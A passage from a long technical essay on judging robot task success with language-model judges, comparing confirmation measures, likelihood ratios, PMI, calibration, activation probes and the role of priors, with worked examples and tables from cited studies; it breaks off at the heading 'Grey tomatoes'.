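The film of the lamp removed nine-tenths of the doubt about goal A, but the film of the apple removed only about a fifth of that about goal B. Z therefore ranks A above B, the reverse of the likelihood ratio's ranking. Z still doesn't measure how probable success is, because a goal that was almost certain beforehand scores 0 if the film doesn't change its probability.

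The motivation for Z is that a measure of support should extend deductive logic. Crupi and colleagues first require that any proof score higher than any inconclusive evidence, and that any refutation score lower. The likelihood ratio and Z both meet this condition. Seven other measures do not, but each becomes Z when divided by the value it takes for conclusive evidence.

The second condition is about swapping the evidence and the hypothesis. Crupi and colleagues agree with Eells and Fitelson that a swap can change positive support. But they conclude that it should not change negative support, because refutation works in both directions. Learning that a card is an ace rules out its being a face card, and learning that it is a face card rules out its being an ace. Of the measures they compare, only Z meets this condition and also has the other symmetries of deductive logic.

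The likelihood ratio can violate the condition when the evidence is fallible. Suppose one card reader reports whether a card is an ace and another reports whether it is a face card. Each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. A report of "ace" multiplies the odds that the other reader reports "face card" by 0.46, while a report of "face card" multiplies the odds that the other reader reports "ace" by 0.50. Crupi and colleagues see no reason for these two factors to differ.

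Glass and McCartney reply that the likelihood ratio has the required symmetry when one statement refutes the other, which may be all that deductive logic demands. They also find a fault in Z. When a record lowers the probability of success, Z equals P(G | E) / P(G) − 1, so it ranks records and goals exactly as PMI does. Two goals then get the same score if a film is equally probable given the success of either, no matter how much its probability given failure differs between them.

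In one experiment, 26 participants knew that an urn contained either 30 black balls and 10 white ones or 15 black and 25 white. After each of ten draws, they judged how strongly the result supported each possibility. The numbers below are the average correlations between their judgements and each measure.

| Measure | Mostly black urn | Mostly white urn |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| Likelihood ratio (rescaled to run from −1 to 1) | 0.740 | 0.754 |
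| Posterior / prior, minus 1 | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| Difference measure | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Posterior | 0.488 | 0.508 |

Z and the likelihood ratio predicted the participants' judgements about equally well, and much better than the probability ratio whose logarithm is PMI. The posterior predicted them worst, so the participants seem to have distinguished the effect of a draw from the resulting probability. These results are evidence about what people mean by support, and a measure that matches that meaning may not be the best one for deciding whether a robot finished a job.

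### The many ways to fail

The main difficulty with the likelihood ratio is that "not achieved" isn't one specific possibility. A robot can fail to peel an apple in one strip by breaking the strip, by dropping the apple or by never moving. Write F₁, F₂ and so on for the different ways of failing. Then

P(E | not-G) = P(F₁ | not-G) × P(E | F₁) + P(F₂ | not-G) × P(E | F₂) + …

The probability of the record given failure is thus an average over the ways of failing, weighted by how common each is. In the photograph example, its value of 0.5 for the one-strip goal assumed that about 55% of failures were broken strips and the rest were unpeeled apples. With other robots, the same photograph gives different ratios:

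| Robot | Share of failures that are broken strips | P(photo \| not achieved) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10% | 0.099 | 9.1 |
| The robot above | 55% | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| Practised | 99% | 0.891 | 1.01 |

The photograph and the goal are the same in every row. For the practised robot, the photograph is almost worthless as evidence, because nearly all its failures also leave a bare apple. The likelihood ratio depends on the prior probabilities of the different kinds of failure, though not on the prior probability of success. As training improves a robot, its failures may look more like successes, so an engineer cannot keep using a ratio that was correct for the beginner.

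Success can also take many forms, so P(E | G) has the same problem. The problem is usually less serious for a narrowly stated goal, but a goal such as "tidy the kitchen" has many acceptable results.

When there are several ways to fail, adding weights of evidence can also give the wrong result. Suppose the camera and the scale under the shelf both always indicate a cup after success. In 90% of failures, the shelf is empty and neither indicates a cup. In the other 10%, the robot has put the wrong cup there and both do. Each reading has a likelihood ratio of 10, so adding their weights would imply a combined ratio of 100. But the two readings occur together in 10% of failures, so the correct combined ratio is 10, and the scale's reading adds no evidence once the camera's is known. Good notes that adding weights usually requires each hypothesis to be specific enough to determine the probability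 of the evidence by itself, which "not achieved" seldom is.

### Comparing specific failures

Some statisticians and philosophers, known as likelihoodists, respond by refusing to compare a hypothesis with its bare negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, they assess only whether evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and only where the probabilities of the evidence are completely objective. The view's prominent defenders include A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall.

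A likelihoodist would use the photograph of the apple to make two comparisons. The photograph favours "peeled in one strip" over "not peeled" by 90 to 1, but does not favour it over "peeled in several strips". Both results hold for all three robots. The engineer can also see from them that the next step is to look at the peel.

The ratio therefore depends heavily on which failures the engineer describes. Comparing success only with a robot that never moved will give a high ratio for almost any film of a robot at work. The list should include the near misses that this robot is likely to produce. Each description should be specific enough that a reader can tell what the film would probably show, so "the strip broke halfway" is better than "something went wrong".

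The engineer might still want one number. *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm* (Bickel, 2014) describes a rule that compares the best-fitting version of each hypothesis. If success has only one version, the rule compares it with the kind of failure that makes the record most probable. For the photograph, that failure is a broken strip, and the ratio is 1. The record's probability under failure as a whole is an average over the kinds of failure, so it can't exceed the probability under the best-fitting kind. The ratio against failure as a whole is therefore at least as high as this one, which makes the rule a cautious choice for someone who doesn't know how common each kind of failure is.

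This view can also be too cautious. Someone can always invent a failure that fits the photograph perfectly, such as the robot leaving the apple alone while a person swapped it for a peeled one. If such failures are allowed, no photograph will favour success. The engineer has to decide in advance which failures to take seriously, and this is partly a judgement about how probable they are. Likelihoodism makes this weighting of failures easier to see, but some of it is still needed. It also doesn't provide a posterior, which requires prior probabilities for success and for every failure on the list.

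### Getting the ratio from a model

If a model's probabilities are coherent, dividing its odds of success with the film by its odds without it gives the likelihood ratio. The same division works for specific failures. An engineer can offer the model "peeled in one strip" and "the strip broke" as answers, divide its odds of the first against the second with the film by the same odds without it, and repeat this for each kind of failure.

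An early version of this division appeared in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), in which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced contextual calibration. They wanted to correct the tendency of GPT-3 and similar models to prefer certain labels whatever text they had to classify. The method gives the model a content-free input, such as "N/A", in place of the text and records the probability of each label. It then divides the label probabilities for real texts by these content-free probabilities. With two labels, this amounts to

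adjusted odds = [P(yes | record) / P(no | record)] / [P(yes | content-free input) / P(no | content-free input)]

In the earlier invented example, a model gave "yes" a total of 0.36 and "no" 0.12 after a film, which are odds of 3 to 1. If it gives them 0.40 and 0.10 after "N/A", the content-free odds are 4 to 1 and the adjusted odds are 0.75. The readout of 0.75 suggested that the robot probably succeeded, but the film actually made the model slightly less inclined to answer "yes". (The two values of 0.75 are a coincidence.)

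Whether 0.75 is a likelihood ratio depends on why the model gave "yes" the higher probability after "N/A". If that probability reflected information that this robot usually succeeds, the content-free odds are prior odds, and dividing by them leaves the likelihood ratio. If it reflected only a general tendency to output "yes", dividing removes a bias, and the result could be closer to the posterior odds that the engineer wanted. The content-free odds may well reflect both, and the calculation does not separate them.

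### TOPReward's success score

Chen and colleagues use a two-part score to decide which robot attempts succeeded. The first part is the late-minus-early margin of "True" over "False" described earlier. For the second, they show the model the whole video, ask whether the robot completed the instruction and take the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". They standardise each part by subtracting its average over all the test episodes and dividing by its standard deviation, then add the two.

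The two parts seem to reflect different views of what a readout should be. If the model updates its probabilities coherently, the first part, late log-odds minus early log-odds, approximates a log likelihood ratio for what happened after the opening. The second part, the log-odds for the whole video, is a posterior. This is my inference from the formulas. Chen and colleagues describe the first part only as the increase in the model's margin for completion.

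On this reading, the sum counts the evidence twice. Log posterior odds are already the log prior odds plus the weight of evidence, so adding the weight again gives

log prior odds + 2 × weight of evidence

before standardising, which changes the proportions. The score therefore gives the film more influence, and the model's initial expectations less, than the posterior alone would.

Measuring the increase in log-odds could be useful if the initial values mostly reflect bias. Suppose the log-odds of "True" rise from −1 to 2 with a towel-folding instruction, and from 2 to 2.5 with a keyboard instruction. The keyboard attempt has the higher final value, but its log-odds already favoured "True" before anything had happened. The towel attempt has the larger increase, 3 compared with 0.5.

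Chen and colleagues tested the score on 279 attempts, of which 150 succeeded and 129 failed. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure.

| Method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| TOPReward success score, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.965 |
| TOPReward success score, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.939 |
| Robometer, trained success detector | 0.930 |
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.728 |

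An untrained model thus did at least as well as a detector trained for the purpose. The smaller model's lead over Robometer is too small to mean much, since a standard formula gives each of the two figures a standard error of about 0.015. Chen and colleagues report results only for the two parts combined, so we can't tell from this test whether the likelihood ratio added anything to the posterior.

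The first part may not be a pure likelihood ratio. The model's log-odds may rise just because the video is longer, and Hu and colleagues found that TOPReward's probability of "True" often rose even when the instruction was wrong. The late margin also averages the last three points, so if the robot reaches the goal at the very end and the log-odds jump only at the final point, the margin includes only a third of the jump.

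Standardising has drawbacks too. A standardised score of zero means only that an attempt was average for its batch, whereas a log likelihood ratio of zero means that the record is evidence for neither success nor failure. If nearly every robot in a batch succeeded, a typical success would score about zero. The score can rank the attempts in a batch, but an engineer with a single film would need averages and standard deviations from earlier attempts to calculate it.

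## Fifth view: output probabilities are not the model's judgement

The first four views each take a different probability to be the model's judgement. Sceptics doubt that any of these probabilities is a judgement. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who say a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally, that the evidence that models have degrees of confidence is inconclusive, and that even if models have them, the usual methods may not measure them.

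A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Keeling and Street consider and reject two non-literal readings of what researchers say about a model's credences. The first is that researchers are referring to the probability of the next token, but they also attribute confidence about films and mathematics to models. The second is that they are referring to useful numbers elicited from a model, without supposing that the numbers reflect anything it believes. But many of these researchers say they want honest models that report their own confidence accurately, and they don't think well-calibrated numbers are enough for honesty, because a model could produce them just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

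The best argument that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, is that credences would explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated environment by typing commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has credences about where things are. But it may instead be relying on statistical patterns in text. Researchers can also use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a sentence, to predict better than chance whether the sentence is true. The activations therefore carry information about truth, but Keeling and Street point out that desires would too if their strength happened to correlate with truth. They conclude that credences are plausible but unproven.

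### Three ways to measure confidence

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence, ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or read the probability of an answer token. Keeling and Street object to the first method because the model samples its reply at random, so the number it states depends partly on chance.

Counting answers over many samples averages out the randomness in each one, but the counts depend on settings that the user chooses. One is the temperature, T, which divides the model's raw token scores. Suppose the score for "yes" is 2 higher than the score for "no", and other tokens are negligible. The model will answer "yes" 88% of the time at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. Another setting is top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p. With T = 1 and p = 0.8, that set contains only "yes", so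 the model always answers "yes". The model's credence, if it has one, presumably doesn't change when a user adjusts these settings.

Keeling and Street think this problem can be solved by setting the temperature to 1, which is usually the value used in training, and p to 1, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged. But they see no positive reason to think that the frequency of an answer equals the model's credence in it. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, agree that equating the two is an extra assumption, which most work on sampling makes implicitly.

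Reading a credence from token probabilities requires a principle that connects tokens to propositions. Keeling and Street consider three. The first equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", but "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm. The second adds up all the affirmative tokens, but some probability goes to irrelevant words, so the totals for yes and no don't sum to one. The third is the renormalised readout described under the second view, which ignores everything except yes and no. They reject it because "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the proposition. If a model gave "Yes" 0.05, "No" 0.01 and "Unlikely" 0.80, for example, the readout would be 0.83, even though the model's most probable answer was "Unlikely". Including the hedges would require a way of combining, say, a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably", and Keeling and Street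 know of no obvious one.

The last objection is that the probabilities change when someone rewords the question. "Did the robot peel the apple?" and "Is it true that the robot peeled the apple?" mean the same thing, and the principle does not determine which of the two answers gives the credence.

### What survives a fixed yes/no question

An engineer who reads the probability of "yes" at temperature 1 draws no samples, so the objections about chance and top-p don't apply. With one token for each answer, changing the temperature makes every readout more or less extreme but never reorders the films or moves a readout across 0.5, though it can move one across a threshold such as 0.9.

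The objection about hedges is much weaker when the prompt lists the permitted answers, since Wiegreffe and colleagues found that models then give those answers nearly all the probability. But the model then can't say that the film doesn't show what happened, so a readout of 0.5 could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any.

Rewording remains a serious problem. Fixing the question makes the number repeatable but doesn't show that another wording would give the same one. TOPReward's results changed a great deal when Chen and colleagues added a chat template. There is also still no positive link between the token and the proposition.

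### Credence as assent

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) defend almost the same formula that Keeling and Street reject. They take a model's credence to be the renormalised readout, calculated over all the ways of assenting and dissenting. They leave out evasions and, deliberately, hedges. Their reason is that a model should say "I am certain" only if its credence is high, and nobody could check whether it does so if the hedge were part of the credence. This is a good reason when hedges are rare, but the formula would still give a credence of 0.83 for the model that mostly answers "Unlikely".

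Hofweber and colleagues don't think that every model has beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, unlike something merely imagined. If developers have trained a model only to predict text, its internal states succeed when they help to predict text, whether or not they represent the world accurately, so the model may have no beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of what those states are for, and connecting the model to its surroundings through a camera might do the same. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters actually reward answers that the raters believe to be true. On this account, an engineer has more reason to speak of a model's judgement if the model was trained for truthfulness.

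The definition doesn't require credences to be coherent. A model might have a credence of 0.8 that the robot peeled the apple and 0.4 that it did not. Hofweber and colleagues would call this irrational, for a reason that goes back to the philosopher James Joyce. The Brier score measures inaccuracy as the sum of the squared distances between the credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The table compares these credences with a coherent pair.

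| Credences (peeled, not peeled) | Brier score if peeled | Brier score if not peeled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth whatever the robot did. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with this advantage.

The account covers only the beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that can lie. Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that the rules for updating on evidence apply to current models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for them. This doubt extends to PMI and the likelihood ratio, which depend on such updating. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence, whereas an ideal reasoner's confidence would have stayed the same.

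### Testing for coherent beliefs

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal that belief attributions should meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and not rest on a single verbal report. Recent experiments test some of these standards.

Matta and colleagues tested coherence, mainly with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions and read the renormalised probability of "True" for each answer. Since only one answer to a question can be right, the probabilities of the different answers should sum to one. The sums differed from one by 4.1 on average, so they were usually far too high. The model gave probabilities near one to several incompatible answers. An engineer could run a similar check by asking the model whether the robot put the cup on the top shelf, then the middle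 one, then the bottom one. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 each time, the three probabilities can't all be a coherent judge's credences.

Matta and colleagues also compared two-step questions, such as where a film's director was born, with their second steps, which name the director. The second step should be at least as easy to answer correctly. But when they measured confidence by how often the sampled answers agreed, it was higher for the two-step question in 31% of cases. They note that either the model's beliefs are incoherent or sampling doesn't reveal them. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which Keeling and Street would count as a distortion.

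Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give a more favourable picture by looking at choices. Some economists and philosophers hold that to have a credence is just to choose as if one had it. Keeling and Street set this view aside because researchers weren't offering choices as evidence, but Smolin and Wilder do offer them. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked three questions about how probable something was and 13 that called for decisions, including bets and choices with stated penalties for each kind of error.

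They then tried to use one hidden number to explain all 16 answers to a case. If that number works like a belief, an observer should be able to infer it from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate, and these models often required a higher probability before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet.

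These results weaken the objection about chance. For the best models, a single written probability, even when sampled at temperature 1, achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Differences between wordings are also less of a problem if each question imperfectly measures the same thing, because then no single wording has to be the right one.

But sampling still mattered in another of their experiments. They had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability each time. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which reasoning the model happened to produce. If a judge reasons before it answers, the probability of "yes" is therefore specific to that run's reasoning, even if the engineer reads it without sampling the final word.

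Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have shown that models really believe things, and a consistent judge can be consistently wrong.

### Reading internal activations

If the answer token is a poor guide, an engineer might look at what the model computes before producing it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the model's activations. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) compared a probe with the renormalised probability of "YES" on the same prompt. Three open models solved grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and harder ones from MATH, then judged their own answers. The probe used the activations of 32 attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of the text) at the point where the verdict would appear. Gulati and Wunder chose the heads and trained the probe on answers already marked right or wrong.

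The last two columns show what share of all the wrong answers a reviewer would find if they could check only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. The "moved probe" column is for a probe trained on the other dataset.

| Model and dataset | Answers wrong | ROC-AUC, P(YES) | ROC-AUC, probe | ROC-AUC, moved probe | Errors found, P(YES) | Errors found, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 | 26.3% | 48.7% |
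| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 30.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 | 20.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 | 8.0% | 10.1% |

The probe found more errors in every row. The gains on MATH look small partly because there was little room for improvement. Nearly half of Llama's MATH answers were wrong, so checking 5% of all its answers could find at most 10.1% of the errors, and the probe found close to that share.

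The activations therefore contain information about errors that the probability of "YES" leaves out. But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of marked answers, while P(YES) used none. Gulati and Wunder suggest that a fairer test would also train a classifier on P(YES) and other output-based scores. When the probe was moved to a different set of problems, it did worse than P(YES) in five of the six rows. The change of problems may not be the only cause, because the models' numerical precision and the permitted length of answers also differed between the two datasets.

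*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) studies judgements that have no reference answer, such as how good a reply to a user is. When models rated the same reply ten times, even the most consistent of the 12 gave its most common rating less than 80% of the time. The paper tests three alternatives: averaging the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, reading the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether the reply is good, and training a probe on the model's activations. The first two matched or beat written ratings at picking the better of two replies, but the probabilities of "yes" bunched near 0 and 1, so they poorly reflected small differences in quality. Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, couldn't follow the prompts for the first two methods. A probe still recovered useful ratings from its activations,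 so at least for this model, the output was not the best guide to what it had computed.

### Does a probe find truth or opinion?

A probe trained on right and wrong answers may learn to detect the model's own judgement of an answer, because models usually approve of their right answers and reject their wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked at cases where a model approved of a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Four models answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then were asked whether they believed their answers. Lu kept only confident verdicts, where the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3.

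The simplest probe subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones. Lu built it on one subject and tested it on the other, comparing wrong answers that the model endorsed with right answers that it rejected. A detector of correctness should score the rejected right answers higher, but in all eight tests the probe scored the endorsed wrong answer higher in most pairs (57% to 87%). Lu selected these conflicts deliberately, so they don't show how common the problem is. Gulati and Wunder's more flexible probe might behave differently, but they acknowledge that they didn't test for this problem.

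This result should worry an engineer who wants to catch confident mistakes, but it might please someone who wants the model's own judgement, since the probe seems to have found something close to that. However, Lu defined the model's opinion by its later yes/no answer, so the experiment shows that activations predict that answer but can't show that the answer expresses a belief.

### The readout as an instrument

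The other alternative is to stop claiming that the number is a belief. People trust a thermometer without attributing beliefs to it, because its readings agree with other evidence of temperature. An engineer can treat a model's output probability the same way by fixing the model, the prompt and the sampling temperature, collecting records of attempts whose outcomes are known, and checking how the probabilities relate to success. Keeling and Street reject this as an account of what most researchers mean, but an engineer can still adopt it as a policy.

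Most of their objections then become practical questions. The engineer can test two wordings of a question and keep the better one. They can also adjust the temperature, as Josef Chen did when he fitted RoboJev's value of 0.9 to known outcomes. A model that only imitates a well-calibrated person is acceptable as long as it keeps imitating that person well. PMI, the likelihood ratio and probes are all candidates on the same terms, whether or not they resemble judgements.

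The drawback is that somebody has to find out what happened in a sample of cases, which is part of the work a general-purpose judge was supposed to save. The results also apply only to conditions like those tested. Gulati and Wunder recommend rechecking a probe whenever the model, the data or the way of generating answers changes, and the same caution applies when an engineer moves a prompt from apples to keyboards.

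Attributing beliefs to a model might help predict its decisions in new conditions, which a list of tested conditions can't do. Smolin and Wilder fitted their account to two of their three areas and used it to predict decisions in the third, and the predictions remained accurate for the most capable models. But the account only predicted the model's other answers, so an engineer who moves a judge to a new task still needs some known outcomes to learn whether those answers are right.

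## Should the prior probability of success count?

Someone has to decide whether a readout should depend on how often the robot usually succeeds, regardless of whether the readout is a belief or an instrument reading. Suppose an engineer has films of two robots trying to put a cup on a shelf. One robot succeeds nine times in ten, and the other succeeds one time in ten. The films are equally good evidence, because each is nine times as probable if the robot succeeded as if it failed.

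| Usual success rate | Posterior | Likelihood ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 9 | 1.61 |

A good track record raises the posterior, leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged and lowers PMI. These three quantities measure different things, so better cameras or models would not settle which one to use.

### Firm and firmer

Carnap pointed out in 1962 that "confirm" can mean "make firm" (absolute confirmation) or "make firmer" (incremental confirmation). Evidence confirms a hypothesis absolutely if it leaves the hypothesis's probability above some threshold. Steel (2007) gives 0.5 as an example in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*.

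Mixing absolute and incremental confirmation leads to absurd results. Carl Hempel, whose work Carnap was discussing, required that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything that follows from it. This rule suits absolute confirmation, because a consequence is at least as probable as the statement that entails it. Another natural rule, that a correct prediction confirms the hypothesis behind it, suits incremental confirmation. Suppose we apply both rules to the statement "there is a cup on the shelf and the lamp next door is on". It correctly predicts a film of a cup on the shelf, so the film would confirm the whole statement, and therefore also that the lamp is on.

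Suppose a log shows only that a robot used a slow, delicate setting to peel an apple. On this setting, the robot rarely breaks the peel but often runs out of time before finishing. The numbers are invented.

| Goal | Probability before the log | Probability after the log |
|---|---|---|
| Peel the apple in one strip | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Peel the apple, in one strip or several | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The log is evidence for the first goal and against the second, although achieving the first would also achieve the second. That is a sensible answer to the question of what the log shows, but not to whether the goal was achieved, because a robot cannot peel an apple in one strip without peeling it. The posterior avoids this problem because it never ranks the narrower goal above the broader one.

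### Linda the bank teller

An experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggests that people confuse these questions. Participants read about a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most thought it more probable that Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. It is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

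Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, propose that people who make this mistake are typically making a sound assessment of how much the description supports each statement, rather than of how probable each statement is. Suppose the description lowers the probability that Linda is a bank teller from 0.02 to 0.01, but raises the share of feminists among bank tellers like Linda from 20% to 80%. The probability that Linda is a feminist bank teller then rises from 0.004 to 0.008. That is still below 0.01, but because it has risen while the probability that she is a bank teller has fallen, "feminist bank teller" scores higher on every incremental measure. They prove that their account does not depend on the choice of measure. They still regard the answers as mistakes, because the question was about probability.

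The experimental evidence is mixed. Jonah Schupbach ran experiments in which the conditions for this explanation had at best a weak effect. Tentori and Crupi (2012) replied in *How the conjunction fallacy is tied to probabilistic confirmation* that those results did not undermine their account, and added new data.

A more direct test separates probability from confirmation. Linda very probably owns an umbrella, but her description doesn't make that any more likely. If high probability causes the fallacy, people should also commit it when the added detail is that she owns an umbrella. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, varied the probability and the confirmation of the added detail separately in four studies, and the results consistently favoured confirmation as the explanation.

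*The conjunction fallacy* (2025) criticizes these studies because the details that the descriptions confirmed were also relevant to the conversation, while the unconfirmed ones were not. In new experiments, people made the mistake more often when a detail was made relevant, even when the detail's probability and confirmation stayed the same. Confusion between probability and support may therefore only partly explain the mistake.

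An engineer who uses an incremental readout to decide which goals a robot achieved builds the same mistake into the system. Given the slow robot's log, a rule that accepts any goal whose probability has risen would accept "the robot peeled the apple in one strip" but not "the robot peeled the apple". The probability of "yes" might have this fault too, since language models learn from text by people who make the mistake. To check, an engineer can ask a model about a compound goal and about each of its parts. If the compound goal ever scores higher than one of its parts, the readout is not a coherent posterior.

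### What a decision needs

Under the second view, an engineer accepted a job when its posterior, p, was above a / (a + b), where a is the cost of accepting a failure and b the cost of rejecting a success. In terms of odds, the same rule is to accept when

p / (1 − p) > a / b

The left side is the posterior odds, which equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds. Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the same rule as a threshold on the likelihood ratio:

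P(E | G) / P(E | not-G) > (a / b) × [1 − P(G)] / P(G)

| Prior | Ratio needed if the errors cost the same | Ratio needed if a false "yes" costs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 891 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 |

An engineer who chose the likelihood ratio to keep the prior out of the judgement still needs the prior to set the threshold. When the household robot tried to peel an apple in one strip, the prior was 0.01 and the likelihood ratio was 24.75. That ratio is good evidence of success, but if false positives and false negatives are equally bad, it would have to exceed 99 for the attempt to count as a success.

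In the bottom row, where the prior is 0.90 and the costs are equal, the engineer should accept some jobs even though the film counts against them. If a film is half as probable after success as after failure, the probability of success falls from 0.90 to 0.82, so the robot still probably did the job. An engineer who wants the film itself to be convincing has an aim besides minimizing costly errors, perhaps having proof to show a customer.

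One good reason to have the model report the likelihood ratio, and to apply the prior afterwards, is that priors go out of date. A film with a likelihood ratio of 50 gives a posterior of 0.34 if the prior is 0.01. If training has since raised the robot's success rate to 0.50, the right posterior is 0.98, and a judge with the old prior built in would reject a job that the robot almost certainly did.

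Separate reporting also helps when an engineer combines several judges. Suppose two cameras film the one-strip attempt, their evidence is independent given success and given failure, and each film has a likelihood ratio of 24.75. The combined odds of success are 24.75 × 24.75 / 99, or about 6.2, which is a probability of 0.86. Each judge by itself reports a posterior of 0.20, or odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds would count the low prior twice and give a probability of only 0.06.

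### A test with captions

*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers the same choice for matching images with captions. It studies VisualGPTScore, the forerunner of VQAScore, which scores a caption by its string probability given the image. Familiar captions get a higher score whatever the image shows, and the paper works out when this helps.

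Write i for the image and t for the caption. They assume that P(i | t), the probability of an image given its caption, is the same in the model's training data and in the test, but that some captions may be more common in one than in the other. Bayes' theorem then implies that the best score for the test is proportional to

P_train(t | i) × P_test(t) / P_train(t)

If captions are as common in the test as in training, the fraction equals 1 and the raw string probability is best. If all captions are equally common in the test, P_test(t) is a constant, and the best ranking is the one that PMI gives. To cover cases in between, the researchers add an exponent, α:

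score = P_train(t | i) / P_train(t)^α

At α = 0 this is the raw probability, and at α = 1 it ranks captions as PMI does. Values in between reduce the prior's influence without removing it. Applying it to success and failure with α = 0.5 would turn a prior of 0.01 into one of about 0.09.

They tested the score with BLIP, a vision-language model from 2022. In one part of the ARO benchmark, the wrong captions are scrambled sentences, such as "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". SugarCrepe uses wrong captions that a language model helped to make plausible. In the Winoground column below, unlike in the scores for the second view, the model only has to pick the right caption for each of two images. The "blind" model is BLIP with random noise in place of the image, so it can only pick the most ordinary caption. All figures are percentages.

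| Method | ARO, scrambled captions | SugarCrepe, replaced words | SugarCrepe, swapped words | SugarCrepe, added words | Winoground, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Blind | 99.1 | 75.9 | 77.1 | 70.9 | – |
| Raw (α = 0) | 99.5 | 93.3 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 27.5 |
| PMI (α = 1) | 44.5 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 85.9 | 33.7 |
| Tuned α | 99.5 | 95.1 | 92.4 | 97.4 | 36.6 |

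The blind model scored 99.1% on the scrambled captions without seeing the images, and removing the prior sharply lowered a nearly perfect score. On Winoground, each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other, so a method that always prefers the more ordinary caption gets no credit. Removing the prior with PMI improved results there.

The researchers expected removing the prior to help on SugarCrepe as well, but full PMI made the results worse and only a tuned exponent improved them. This may be because the prior was still useful. The blind model was right at least 70% of the time, so the true captions were still more ordinary than the false ones. The score also averages over the length of the caption, which the derivation does not, so the best exponent need not match the theory. On two large caption-matching tasks and an image-classification task, the best exponents were between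 0.67 and 0.82. PMI was much better than the raw score on all three but corrected too much.

Whether a prior helps depends partly on how the test was designed. In an older collection of questions about images, the answer to "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, so a model could do very well on that question without looking at the image. Similarly, a judge that always approves will be right 98% of the time if the robot succeeds that often, but only half the time on a test with equal numbers of successes and failures.

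The prior in these experiments is the frequency of a caption, which is weak evidence of how often a robot succeeds. But an engineer can use the formula to divide out the model's prior odds and multiply by the odds from a measured success rate. In the earlier "N/A" example, a model gave "yes" odds of 3 to 1 after a film and 4 to 1 without it, a ratio of 0.75. For a robot that succeeds nine times in ten, the prior odds are 9, so the posterior odds are 6.75, a probability of 0.87. For a robot that succeeds one time in ten, the posterior probability is 0.08. This is more informative than tuning α, but it works only if the baseline correctly measured the model's prior odds.

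### Grey tomatoes

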